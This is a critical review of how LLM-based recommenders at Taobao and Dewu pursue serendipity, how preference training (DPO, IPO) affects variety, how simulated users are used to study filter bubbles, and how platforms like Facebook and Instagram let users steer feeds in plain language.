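The direct way to find out whether a recommendation was serendipitous is to ask the user. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that serendipity is hard to evaluate because it is subjective, and uses a survey of Taobao shoppers to test whether language models can judge it in the shoppers' place. Surveys yield far too few answers to train on, so Xi and colleagues use a rule that needs only logs. They count a click as serendipitous if the feed had shown the user nothing from that product's category on the last ten days the user visited. The categories are the finest in Taobao's product tree.

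The rule counts many ordinary clicks as surprises. Someone who buys cat litter every two months may see none in between, so each new purchase counts as a surprise. So does a click on trail-running shoes by someone who has seen only road-running shoes, if the tree puts the two in different categories. The window also varies between people, covering ten days for a daily visitor and ten months for a monthly one. A feed could even show one category per visit and rotate through the same eleven. Every click would then count as serendipitous, although the user would see nothing new after the first round.

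The rule also excludes some products that would surprise the user. It rules out a novel by an unknown author if the feed has shown other novels, and a pottery kit if the user ignored a different one last week. For its live tests, Taobao loosened the rule so that a product from an unfamiliar brand or seller could apparently qualify even if its category was familiar, such as a familiar kind of shoe from a new shop.

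### Profiles in place of long histories

A Taobao history can run to thousands of actions, so SERAL condenses it into three short profiles:

- The fixed profile lists basic facts and statistics about the user, which the system copies from a database into a template.
- The short-term profile covers the past two to four weeks. A language model reads the user's searches and purchases, reasons about what they suggest, and writes tags for preferred products, brands and features, likely hobbies and likely uses.
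- The long-term profile summarises tags that recur regularly in the short-term profiles.

The language model sometimes invents tags. The system catches these by checking whether a tag is already in a pool of trusted tags for that user, and whether it fits the products in the user's history. It then selects from the trustworthy tags to build the profile. The checks make the profiles more reliable, but they favour interests the system has already identified. In the deployed version, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters writes the profiles and updates them every 15 days.

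### Learning from examples, then from pairs

A separate and much smaller model, SerenGPT, makes the suggestions. Its training has five steps:

1. The engineers collect clicks that satisfy the ten-day rule. Some come from Taobao's ordinary recommender, and others from suggestions by language models, which could draw on trends outside the platform.
2. A model at the level of GPT-4 reads each user's profile and history and decides whether the click was really serendipitous. People check its reasoning, and the corrected labels train a smaller model to label further clicks cheaply.
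3. The engineers fine-tune SerenGPT to write the title of the next serendipitous product, given the three profiles and the user's recent behaviour.
4. SerenGPT writes several titles for each user, and a GPT-4-level "teacher" scores them from 1 to 6. Each pair consists of a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring title. People decide when the scores are close.
5. Further training makes the better title in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

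The labelling in the second step can remove accidental clicks and some of the clicks on cat litter. But it can only reject existing clicks, so a product the user was never shown never becomes a training example.

### Why the usual pair training made suggestions repetitive

The team first tried training on pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method. It compares the model with a fixed reference, typically a copy of the model from before this stage, and measures how far training has moved the better title ahead of the worse one:

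gap = ln(new probability of better title / old probability) − ln(new probability of worse title / old probability)

DPO then minimises

DPO loss = ln(1 + e^(−τ × gap))

where τ is meant to control how closely the model stays to the reference. This loss falls as the gap grows, and never reaches zero. With τ at 0.5, it is 0.47 for a gap of 1, 0.08 for a gap of 5 and 0.007 for a gap of 10, so training can always improve the score by pushing the titles further apart.

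*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows when this causes trouble. If one option wins every comparison, there are no opposing judgments to limit the gap, and the model ends up giving the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ. This is likely with small samples. When 80% of people prefer an option, three judges will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and DPO will treat the preference as certain. SerenGPT's pairs probably had this problem, since most would have a single verdict from the teacher.

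Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the gap a target:

IPO loss = (gap − 1/(2τ))²

When τ is 0.5, the target gap is 1. Suppose SerenGPT initially gives a camera a 2% chance and another pair of running shoes 4%, and the teacher prefers the camera. If training raises the camera to 3% and lowers the shoes to 2.2%, the gap is ln(1.5) − ln(0.55), or about 1. The loss is then almost zero, so it stops widening the gap, and SerenGPT can still suggest the shoes. Xi and colleagues print a minus sign in front of this loss, presumably by mistake, because training would then drive the gap away from its target. They also add the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with a weight of 0.2.

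IPO's fixed target discards the size of the teacher's preference, so a pair that the teacher scored 6 and 1 gets the same target as a pair scored 4 and 3. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that IPO strengthens the training signal for pairs that are hard to separate and weakens it for easy ones. Researchers are still looking for better ways to prevent over-optimization. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree.

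Xi and colleagues compared the training methods by having each version of SerenGPT write 30 titles per user. KTO, which they tried before making any pairs, learns from single suggestions labelled good or bad. The hit rate is the share of users for whom the retrieved categories included the category of the serendipitous product they had clicked.

| Training | Different titles out of 30 | Categories retrieved | Hit rate |
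|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 29.2 | 83.0 | 0.548 |
| KTO | 23.7 | 25.3 | 0.432 |
| DPO | 25.5 | 56.7 | 0.485 |
| IPO | 30.0 | 106.8 | 0.553 |

Compared with fine-tuning alone, DPO and KTO made the suggestions more repetitive, while IPO made them more varied. Xi and colleagues also say IPO is more accurate, but its hit rate is only 0.005 higher than that of fine-tuning alone. IPO also retrieved 29% more categories, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one by chance.

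### From a title to a product

Because a title may match nothing in stock, Taobao searches its catalogue for similar products by keyword and by vector, and a fast ranking model keeps the best. Taobao caches the results for 24 hours, so no language model has to run if the user opens the app during that time. The main ranker then combines the cached products with its usual candidates. Google's engineers suspected that their ranker held back recommendations that matched new interests. Taobao's engineers gave the cached products extra weight to override their own ranker.

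SerenGPT does not change once deployed, but the models that turn its titles into products keep learning from users' responses, so that part of the system remains in a feedback loop. Some meaning is also lost when titles are turned into products. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a later system in the same feed, gives the example of a "rotating adjustable badminton racket stand", a phrase that fits a broad mix of products. That system's language model also writes codes for particular kinds of item. The codes are more exact than such phrases, but they partly reflect which users engaged with which items, so they bring back some of the associations in the logs.

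### The offline test

Xi and colleagues trained SerenGPT on nine tenths of their 19,141 serendipity examples and tested it on the rest. For each test example, they mixed the product the user had clicked with 99 randomly chosen products that were not serendipitous for that user. SerenGPT wrote one product title, and a matching program ranked the 100 products by their similarity to it. The table shows how often the clicked product ranked near the top.

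| Method | First place | Top three | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| SerenEnhance, no language model | 0.190 | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.212 |
| LLM4Seren, untrained language model | 0.068 | 0.189 | 0.282 | 0.497 |
| SerenPrompt, tuned language model | 0.084 | 0.333 | 0.572 | 0.871 |
| SerenGPT | 0.286 | 0.463 | 0.556 | 0.676 |

Xi and colleagues report that SerenGPT improved first-place results by more than 200% over SerenPrompt. The improvement over SerenEnhance, the best older method on that measure, was 51%. SerenPrompt did better in the top five and top ten because it scores all 100 products, whereas SerenGPT depends on one title. If that title is wrong, the matching program has little other information to use. SerenPrompt is impractical on Taobao, where it took 35 seconds to score just 100 candidates.

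The test is also easier than the real task, because most random products have nothing to do with the user. A method can therefore score well by recognising relevant products, even if it can't tell which ones would be surprising. The right answers come from Taobao's own rule and labelling process, so the scores partly measure how well SerenGPT learned the definition of serendipity it was trained on. Of the two competing methods that use a language model, only SerenPrompt was trained on the same examples.

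Xi and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system:

| Version | First place | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Full SerenGPT | 0.286 | 0.676 |
| Without profiles | 0.251 | 0.645 |
| Without the check on clicks | 0.262 | 0.631 |
| Without IPO | 0.177 | 0.563 |
| More fine-tuning instead of IPO | 0.270 | 0.662 |
| DPO instead of IPO | 0.251 | 0.619 |
| KTO instead of pairs | 0.286 | 0.610 |

They conclude from the large drop without IPO that preference training is critical. But half of the training data was reserved for IPO, so the version without it also learned from less data. When they used that half for more fine-tuning, nearly all of the drop disappeared, and this version did slightly better than the full one on the top-three measure. The remaining difference of 0.016 on the first-place measure could be due to chance, since there were fewer than 2,000 test cases.

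The version trained with KTO tied with the full system for first place in this test, although KTO's titles led to only about a quarter as many categories as IPO's. The stronger argument for IPO is therefore variety, which the test does not measure.

### How much a small model knows

SERAL justifies using a language model by its extensive world knowledge, yet its SerenGPT is built on Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which has only half a billion parameters. A model of this size has much less world knowledge than the GPT-4-level models used to train it, and is particularly likely to lack the obscure links that would justify using a language model at all.

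The untrained model has some useful knowledge. LLM4Seren used the same small model without any training, and it placed the right product in the top ten about half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for a random order. Xi and colleagues had a model predict the user's next serendipitous search instead of a product. The untrained model matched the real search 28% of the time, and the fully trained one 35%. But a model could get many of these right by staying close to the interests in the prompt, which takes little knowledge of the wider world.

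The larger models write the profiles, select which clicks are good examples and score the pairs. The scoring can't add ideas, because it only compares titles that SerenGPT generated. Some of the original examples began as suggestions from language models, and these could teach SerenGPT links it hadn't learned. But the first stage of fine-tuning used only about 8,600 examples, too few to pass on much of a large model's knowledge about a catalogue of billions of products. SerenGPT probably learned mainly what makes a surprising suggestion good from the larger models.

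No published comparison varies the size of the model. A simple test would have the teacher write 30 titles for each of several thousand users, run them through the same retrieval system, and compare the clicks with those on SerenGPT's suggestions. If the teacher's titles drew no more clicks, the extra world knowledge in a larger model would seem to matter little.

Taobao has since moved to larger models. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in the same feed whose models have on the order of a hundred billion parameters and were trained partly on examples generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The system raised the variety of categories that each user clicked by 6.96%, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of larger models, because the profiles and the retrieval method also changed. Part of the gain may also have come from users viewing more products, since product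 page views rose by 9.47%.

### Two steps out from a search

The fashion shopping app Dewu, which has tens of millions of users, gives its language model a route to follow. Yong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs*, argue that a model asked for new interests in a single step often gives answers that are familiar, irrelevant, or too broad or narrow. Their system has the model build a small graph for each user, in which points stand for searches, needs and products, and lines connect related ones:

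1. The model starts from the user's age, gender and searches over the past 30 days.
2. It steps up from each search to the broader need behind it. A search for a tent might lead to spending time outdoors.
3. It steps down from the need to other products or topics that would meet it, such as binoculars for birdwatching.

To catch errors, several copies of the model answer separately, are given each other's answers and revise their own, over one or more rounds, until the answers match. Doing this for every user would take a lot of computation, so the engineers used DeepSeek-R1 to produce 30,000 examples with reasoning and fine-tuned the smaller QwQ-32B on them. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, which still makes it 64 times the size of SerenGPT's base model. The app stores each user's new interests for up to seven days and updates them sooner if the user makes another search.

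Searching by similarity for products that match a new interest returns relevant products that people seldom buy. An ordinary two-tower model returns products that sell, but it has learned only from the user's old interests, so it tends to return products that match those. Yong and colleagues feed the new interest into the user's side of a two-tower model. In training, they pair the same user with different interests and reward the model for matching each product to the interest it belongs to. They also train the model to predict clicks. For each user, the live system looks up as many as 16 interests and retrieves 40 products for each interest.

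On a test set of 1,000 users, 96% of the results got the top mark for surprise and usefulness. This is weak evidence, because the marks came from the company's own criteria, not from shoppers, and no other method was marked for comparison. The criteria also require interests to be common, which works against the obscure interests that logs are most likely to miss.

The live test involved a random 10% of Dewu's users. Yong and colleagues count a product as novel if none of the user's last 200 clicks were in its broad category.

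| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of products shown that were novel | +4.62% |
| Share of clicks that were on novel products | +4.85% |
| Broad categories clicked per user | +0.21% |
| Viewing time per user | +0.15% |

Novelty increased without reducing viewing time, but people clicked on very few extra categories. As in Google's tests, the control group did not receive unfamiliar products from another source, so the model's suggestions could not be compared with them.

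Yong and colleagues also conclude that the rest of the recommender picked up users' new interests, which would break the feedback loop. Novel products made up 14.24% of what the control group saw. In the test group, they made up 26.53% of what the new system retrieved and 16.17% of what the other systems retrieved. These figures are hard to reconcile with the headline rise of 4.62%. A 4.62% rise from 14.24% gives 14.90%, which is lower than both of the test group's rates, so it can't be their average. Perhaps the rise was 4.62 percentage points, to 18.86%, in which case about a quarter of the products shown came from the new system. Or the test group's rates may describe products retrieved, many of which users never saw. In that case, comparing them with what the control group saw can't show whether the feedback loop was broken.

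### One shopper on both apps

Suppose Lin, who is 29 and runs marathons, has an account on each app. This month she has searched for running shoes and a knee support.

A Taobao user's profiles might describe her as a 29-year-old woman with a sore knee and a long-standing interest in running. SerenGPT might then generate product titles for a foam roller, a waterproof camera and a coffee set. The output doesn't include reasons, so an engineer can't tell whether the model suggested the camera because its general knowledge links races with travel, or because other runners in the training data clicked on cameras. If the profiles are wrong about her knee, the titles will reflect the mistake.

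On Dewu, the model might go from the knee support to a broader need, exercising without injury, and then to a product that meets it, such as swimming goggles. An engineer can read these steps and spot a bad one. But every suggestion has to meet a need that the model infers from Lin's searches. It could suggest a pottery kit only if it inferred a need that pottery would also meet, such as relaxing after training.

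The apps would also disagree about which of her clicks were new:

| Lin clicks on | Taobao's training rule | Dewu's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A foam roller, a type of product not shown lately, in the broad category of sport | New | Not new |
| A camera, shown last week but never clicked | Not new | New |
| Cat litter, which she buys every two months | New | Not new |
| A pottery kit, never shown or clicked | New | New |

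SERAL raised clicks on unfamiliar products by 29.56% in a two-week live test. This result can't be compared with Dewu's 4.85% because the two figures count different things. For example, a foam roller could count toward SERAL's figure but not Dewu's.

The choice of input also matters. Lin decides what to search for, so her searches can reveal an interest in products the feed has never shown her. Searches are the only behaviour Dewu's system uses, while Taobao's also uses her purchases and other recent behaviour, which the feed has already influenced. But if Lin stops searching and only scrolls, Dewu's model has only her age and gender, and is likely to suggest products it associates with 29-year-old women.

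## Simulating many rounds of feedback

A test that lasts a few weeks covers only the start of a feed's narrowing. In the two-topic example, sport's share of the feed grew by five percentage points in the first round and reached 97% after 20 rounds.

Looking only at the end of a long simulation can also mislead. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the feedback loop makes each person's purchases more varied. Four months later, Barlacchi and colleagues called that increase illusory, because variety fell when they followed the simulated users through 24 monthly retrainings.

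Some of the narrowing measured in the new result may come from longer histories rather than from changed tastes. The result uses a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly a person's choices are spread over the items in their history. Suppose a listener always picks among three artists with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. After three songs, the listener may have played each artist once, which gives a Gini of 0. After 100 songs, the counts will be near 60, 30 and 10, and the Gini will be about 0.33, although the listener's tastes have not changed.

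A closed-loop simulation runs the whole cycle on a computer, so researchers can retrain a recommender many times and give rival recommenders the same starting users. Yang and colleagues built one called RecLoop, in which a language model plays each shopper:

1. A language model reads a real Amazon customer's purchases and reviews and writes a first-person profile of that shopper.
2. The recommender shows the shopper five products.
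3. Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, reads the profile, the shopper's recent choices and the product descriptions. It picks one product or none.
4. The system adds the choice to the shopper's history and retrains the recommender on everyone's histories.
5. The cycle runs 15 times. Every five rounds, the language model reviews the shopper's choices and updates the profile.

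### How an item becomes a code

Yang and colleagues asked whether generative recommenders narrow feeds more than older designs do. A generative recommender generates an item's code token by token instead of scoring a list of items. *PLUM* (2025) describes one that YouTube has launched. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta also feed such codes into conventional ranking models.

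Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, introduced a generative recommender called TIGER. It makes a code for each product as follows:

1. A text encoder, already trained on general text, turns the product's title, price, brand and category into a vector.
2. A smaller network compresses the vector to 32 numbers.
3. The system compares these with a codebook of 256 reference vectors, picks the nearest one and records its number as the first code.
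4. It subtracts that reference vector and matches the remainder against a second codebook, then does the same with a third.
5. A fourth number distinguishes products that have the same first three codes.

For example, a product's vector might have only two numbers, (6, 1). If the nearest entry in the first codebook is number 2, at (5, 0), the remainder is (1, 1). If the nearest entry to that remainder in the second codebook is number 1, at (1, 0), the new remainder is (0, 1). Entry 3 of the third codebook might match this exactly, making the code 2-1-3. The first number in the code gives the product's approximate position, and the later ones make finer corrections. A product coded 10-21-35 should therefore resemble one coded 10-21-40 more than one coded 10-23-32.

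A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then takes the codes of a user's past items and predicts the code of the next one. It can recommend a product nobody has bought yet, because a product's code can be made from its description alone.

Engineers can also build codes from behaviour, starting with vectors that an ordinary recommender has learned from purchases. Text codes would put two brands of stapler close together, while behaviour codes might put a stapler near the printer paper that people buy with it. Behaviour codes can help predict purchases, but they also reproduce the gaps and popularity bias in the logs.

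### A language model's design without its knowledge

TIGER has a language model's architecture but very little of its world knowledge. It has about 13 million parameters and learns to recommend from sequences of item codes alone. Some general knowledge enters through the text encoder, which can detect when two descriptions have similar meanings. But TIGER has no other source of knowledge about why someone who buys one product might want a very different one.

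The other generative recommender in RecLoop, OneRec, does build on a language model. Yang and colleagues ran an open version of Kuaishou's OneRec, presented by Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) in *MiniOneRec*. This version starts from the language model Qwen2.5 and adds training tasks that link item codes to words. Kong and colleagues describe the original as trained on codes alone, so results for the open version may not apply to it.

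To measure how much a pretrained language model helps, Kong and colleagues also trained their recommender from random starting weights. On office products, the pretrained version included the user's next purchase in its top ten 16.3% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the version that started from random weights. But that version was also trained without the tasks linking codes to words, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

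Another test by Kong and colleagues suggests that factual knowledge is only part of the benefit. They gave Qwen people's purchase histories without training it to recommend. Its top ten included the next office product 7.3% of the time when the histories consisted of codes, but only 0.6% when they consisted of titles. The codes meant nothing to Qwen without that training, so it probably succeeded by spotting patterns in them. *PLUM* also reports a benefit from starting with a pretrained model. However, Kong and colleagues' comparisons cover accuracy, and *PLUM* leaves to future work how to make the candidates more varied.

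### Fifteen rounds in RecLoop

Yang and colleagues compared TIGER and OneRec with SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which give every item its own ID and score the items directly. They tested all four with 4,905 simulated shoppers and 2,420 office products, and again with 19,412 simulated shoppers and 11,924 toys and games.

| Measure | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between users, office products, round 15 | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
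| Overlap between users, toys, round 15 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Gini coefficient, toys, round 1 | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.933 | 0.903 |
| Gini coefficient, toys, round 15 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.970 | 0.916 |

With lists of five, an overlap of 0.223 means that two shoppers typically see almost two of the same products, while an overlap of 0.064 means they share about 0.6 of a product on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally make users less alike than older designs do. The results for office products support this, but for toys, OneRec finished with the highest overlap of the four recommenders, after peaking at 0.103 in round 4.

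Concentration on popular items rose under every recommender on both datasets. On office products, the final Gini coefficients ranged from 0.966 for OneRec to 0.993 for SASRec. If m of n products share all impressions equally, the Gini coefficient is 1 − m/n, so these values would correspond to about 82 and 17 of the 2,420 products sharing all impressions equally. On toys, the generative recommenders had the smallest increases, but only because their recommendations were already highly concentrated in the first round. Mamba4Rec ended with by far the least concentration on that dataset.

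The variety of categories shown to each shopper also fell in most cases, with the sharpest early drops under SASRec and Mamba4Rec. OneRec was an exception on toys, where variety across the most specific categories stayed at about 1.5 times its first-round level. However, Yang and colleagues compare each recommender with its own first round, which favours a recommender that starts with little variety. OneRec also showed a smaller part of the toy catalogue than the others.

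We can't tell how much of this narrowing comes from the feedback loop, because RecLoop has no comparison in which the recommender stops retraining. Chaney and colleagues included one in their much simpler simulation. RecLoop also instructs the language model to follow its profile strictly and stay consistent with its earlier choices. Real shoppers get bored or buy presents for other people, and these instructions discourage both.

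### Different products from fewer regions

Item codes let researchers see where in the catalogue a generative recommender is narrowing. For office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27.0% of TIGER's recommendations in round 1 and 86.6% in round 15.

A shopper might not notice that the recommendations have narrowed. Suppose the first list contains a pen, a desk lamp, a stapler, a calendar and a mouse mat, each with a different first code, and a later list contains five different pens, all with the same first code. The entropy of the first codes has fallen from 1.61 to 0, even though both lists contain five products and the third codes may be equally varied in both.

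Yang and colleagues found that this pattern was clearest in TIGER. On office products, entropy fell by 53.6% for the first code, 40.4% for the second and 13.4% for the third. For OneRec, the decreases were 18.4%, 18.9% and 13.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the later codes act as a buffer that preserves variety within each region.

That is partly because products that share their first two codes must differ in the third, unless only the extra number tells them apart. A list of different products therefore tends to have varied third codes, even if the differences are trivial. The fall in the variety of first codes is better evidence of narrowing. It also loosely resembles the real short-video logs, where broad categories narrowed but the finest ones did not. The resemblance is only loose because a first code need not match any category that a person would recognise.

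The source of the codes had a less consistent effect. On office products, TIGER used far fewer different codes at the finest level when the codes came from behaviour instead of text, while OneRec hardly changed. On toys, OneRec lost less variety at the finer levels with behaviour codes. Text codes are therefore not a reliable remedy, although they avoid copying popularity bias directly from the logs.

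Yang and colleagues also compared three sizes of OneRec on toys. The table shows how many of the 256 codes at each level the smallest and largest models still used in round 15.

| Model size | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 63 | 119 | 70 |
| 3 billion parameters | 129 | 241 | 233 |

They conclude that recommendations narrow less with larger models. But these counts combine the recommendations to all 19,412 shoppers. A larger model could use more codes by giving each shopper a different narrow range of products, so the counts don't show that any one shopper's feed was wider. The differences between model sizes were also smaller for office products.

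RecLoop also can't show whether world knowledge makes a feed more varied. OneRec has more world knowledge than TIGER, but even the smallest OneRec is nearly 40 times TIGER's size, and larger language models differ from smaller ones in more than their knowledge. A better test would run Kong and colleagues' two versions of one model through the same 15 rounds, with the same training tasks but with one version starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights.

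### Trying out remedies in SimTok

Simulations also let researchers test remedies that a company might hesitate to try on real users. *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated viewers of a short-video app, including the history fan who came to want only Soviet leaders. Its experiments used 20 simulated viewers and about 4,000 real videos. The language model received only each video's title, tags, category and creator's popularity. In each round, a simple collaborative filtering model recommended five videos to each viewer. The viewer could watch, like, comment on, save, skip or dislike each one, and the recommender trained on the responses.

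The language model received each viewer's age, gender, type of city, phone price and interests, along with either a reason for using the app, such as entertainment or escapism, or a set of random personality scores. Variety dropped sharply in the first few rounds in both cases. It then partly recovered among viewers given a reason but stayed low among those given personality scores. All the viewers' tastes were invented, so this difference mainly shows how much the result depends on the wording of the profile.

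The first remedy changed the share of videos in the opening round that matched the viewer's stated interests, which was half by default. Lowering it to a quarter or zero increased variety and kept satisfaction high. Raising it to 100% produced the most variety by the end but lowered satisfaction. Sukiennik and colleagues conclude that less matching leads to more variety, which does not fit this last result. With 20 viewers, the irregular pattern could easily be due to chance.

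The second remedy changed how strongly each response affected training:

| Scheme | Watch | Like | Comment | Save | Skip | Dislike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Lower variety and satisfaction than progressive |
| Simple | 1 | not used | not used | not used | 0 | not used | Moderate variety, very low satisfaction |
| Progressive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Much more variety, high satisfaction |
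| Reversed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Least variety, highest satisfaction |

In a 2024 study of real logs, Sukiennik suspected that recommenders give too much weight to likes, shares and comments. In SimTok, however, the scheme that gave the most weight to comments and saves increased variety. That scheme also penalised skips and doubled the penalty for dislikes, so the penalties may have caused the increase. A platform could test this by changing only the penalties.

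### Comparing simulated users with people

Sukiennik and colleagues say that language models can replicate how real users and recommenders interact, but they did not compare their simulated viewers' behaviour with that of real viewers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate RecLoop against real behaviour either. Other researchers have made such comparisons, with mixed results.

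*AlignUSER* (2026) compares several simulators with real online shoppers, who viewed an average of 5.3 pages per session. Shoppers in Agent4Rec, an earlier simulator, averaged 4.0 pages, and their purchase rate differed from that of real shoppers by 12.1 points. AlignUSER's own simulator, which is given extra training to predict the results of actions, averaged 5.1 pages, with a purchase-rate gap of 2.5 points. This is good evidence that training can make the amount of activity realistic, but it doesn't establish that simulated shoppers choose as wide a range of products as real ones, which matters more for studying filter bubbles.

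Evidence from website design suggests that simulated users may vary less than real people. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared where people and a GPT model first clicked in tests of web pages. The model's clicks were less varied, with an entropy of 0.43 compared with 0.61 for people. If simulated shoppers are similarly uniform, their histories will become more alike, and a recommender trained on those histories will probably show different shoppers more of the same products. The simulation would then exaggerate the overlap between users.

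Simulated users may also accept recommendations too readily. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), they tend to accept most film suggestions whatever their stated tastes, while real users reject nearly half. Each undeserved acceptance reinforces a wrong guess by the recommender and can speed up the feedback loop.

Written profiles cause problems of their own. In SimTok, one simulated viewer skipped a video about a cheap phone because its profile gave a phone budget of 2,000–3,000 yuan, although people often watch videos about things they would never buy. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changes what that user likes. This casts doubt on Feng and colleagues' measure of escape potential, because their explorers and passive users had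 different activity settings.

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) found that agents' written descriptions were a poor guide to which new forums they would join on Moltbook, a forum site for AI agents. A list of the ten most popular forums included 2.3% of an agent's later choices on average, compared with 0.1% for a list of ten forums matched to the agent's description. About 37% of active agents had no description, and nobody built these agents to imitate people, so the result only suggests that a profile may not control an agent's behaviour as its designer expects.

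*Generative Agents Navigating Digital Libraries* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that simulated library users closely resembled people in their searches, the results they clicked and when they stopped. More than 90% of their clicks fitted their profiles, but a simulator that follows its profiles too literally would also score well on that measure. Searching a library is also a more constrained task than browsing a shop or a video feed, where people often have no particular goal. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) notes that simulators still make little use of the context in which people choose, though recommender researchers have studied it extensively.

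Yang and colleagues defend RecLoop as a controlled comparison, in which every recommender faces the same simulated shoppers. This is reasonable if the simulation's errors affect all four recommenders equally, but they may not. OneRec and the simulated shoppers both come from the Qwen family of language models, so they may associate products in similar ways. TIGER, SASRec and Mamba4Rec do not have that link, and nobody knows whether it makes OneRec's feeds look wider or narrower. Repeating the test with shoppers played by a different language model would help settle this.

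RecLoop also ran each setting only once. Simulating thousands of shoppers does not make up for this, because a chance event early in a run can change the training data for every later round. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, ran each setting of their simulator three times. In one experiment, average revenue from viewers' gifts rose from 5,491 to 5,690 when a language model helped video creators plan their posts. The standard deviations were 353 and 484, so the gain was smaller than the typical variation between runs. In RecLoop, the gap between 0.050 and 0.057 on toys could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.223 and 0.064 on office products is more likely to be real, but only further runs could confirm it.

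The most useful check would be to simulate an experiment whose result is already known. For example, researchers could give simulated listeners either Spotify's popular podcasts or its personalised ones, and see whether personalisation lowers the entropy of each listener's choices by about 11%, as it did in the real experiment. If the simulation didn't reproduce that drop, researchers would have little reason to trust the same simulated users over 15 rounds. The later rounds would be uncertain even if it did, because the real experiment never retrained its recommender on the listeners' responses.

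## Letting people say what they want in their own words

In most of the systems described so far, the platform decides how varied a feed should be. A newer kind of control lets users decide by typing a request such as "less football, more local history". Google's written profiles also put interests into words, but a language model infers those interests from what people watch rather than from their requests.

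Requests in a user's own words can narrow a feed as well as widen it. If someone asks for only football and gets it, the result is closer to an echo chamber than a filter bubble, because the user chose the narrowing. People can also ask only for things they can name, so a football fan who has never thought about pottery will not request it.

### From a sentence to a different feed

Trattner (2026), a researcher who studies news recommenders, writes in the essay *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta uses large language models to interpret what Facebook users write. Meta's public descriptions leave out the engineering, but a recommender with the usual two stages, retrieval and ranking, has only a few places to apply a request. The language model would first turn a request such as "less football, more local history" into topic labels marked down or up. The system could then search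 for local history videos during retrieval, or change the scores of both topics during ranking. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that an older button, "Show More", temporarily raises the ranking score of a reel (a short video) and of others like it, and that its counterpart, "Show Less", lowers it.

If a user asks for less football and more local history, ranking alone can reduce the football by moving down videos that are already among the candidates. It can only show more local history if retrieval found some.

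Requests are harder to handle when the user asks for less football and then keeps clicking on it. Suppose they have clicked on 60 of the last 100 football videos, so the system estimates a 60% chance of a click. It could count the request as evidence equal to another 100 football videos shown without a click, which lowers the estimate to 60/200, or 30%. Or it could leave the estimate alone and halve football's score, either until the user says otherwise or for a fixed period. The table shows the score if the user continues to see 20 football videos a day and clicks on 60% of them.

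| How the system treats the request | At once | After 5 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence, mixed with later clicks | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| As a standing rule | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| As a rule that expires after three days | 30% | 60% | 60% |

According to Trattner, Meta says it combines written instructions with its existing signals, which suggests something like the first row. He argues that an explicit removal or pause should instead last for its stated time unless the user changes it. He gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness a friend might have. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

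Clicks should sometimes count against a request, because people may ask for local history and then skip every video about it. This argument is weaker for removals, because someone who asks for less football and still clicks on it may be trying to break that habit. Trattner accepts that a platform can adjust milder "show less" requests in response to behaviour, provided it makes this clear.

### What the platforms offer

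Facebook introduced its written controls on 13 October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add or remove topics from the interests the system has inferred for them, or type what they want into a chatbot prompt. The controls cover both the main feed and Reels, and Facebook says changes take effect immediately. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it.

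Instagram's version began with Reels in the United States in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes an AI-written summary that users can edit, listing the topics behind their recommendations. The app can label posts it recommends because of a listed topic, for example "From Running", so users can see some of the effect of their choices.

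These controls differ most in how strictly the system follows them and how long they last. The table also draws on Meta's list of settings, *User Control*, and PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

| Control | What the user provides | Effect, as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | Topics or a written request | Immediate, combined with other signals |
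| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | Topics to see more or less of | Recommendations adapt across the app |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | A request in a public post | Lasts three days |
| TikTok, "Manage Topics" | Topic settings | Adjusts topics without removing any entirely |
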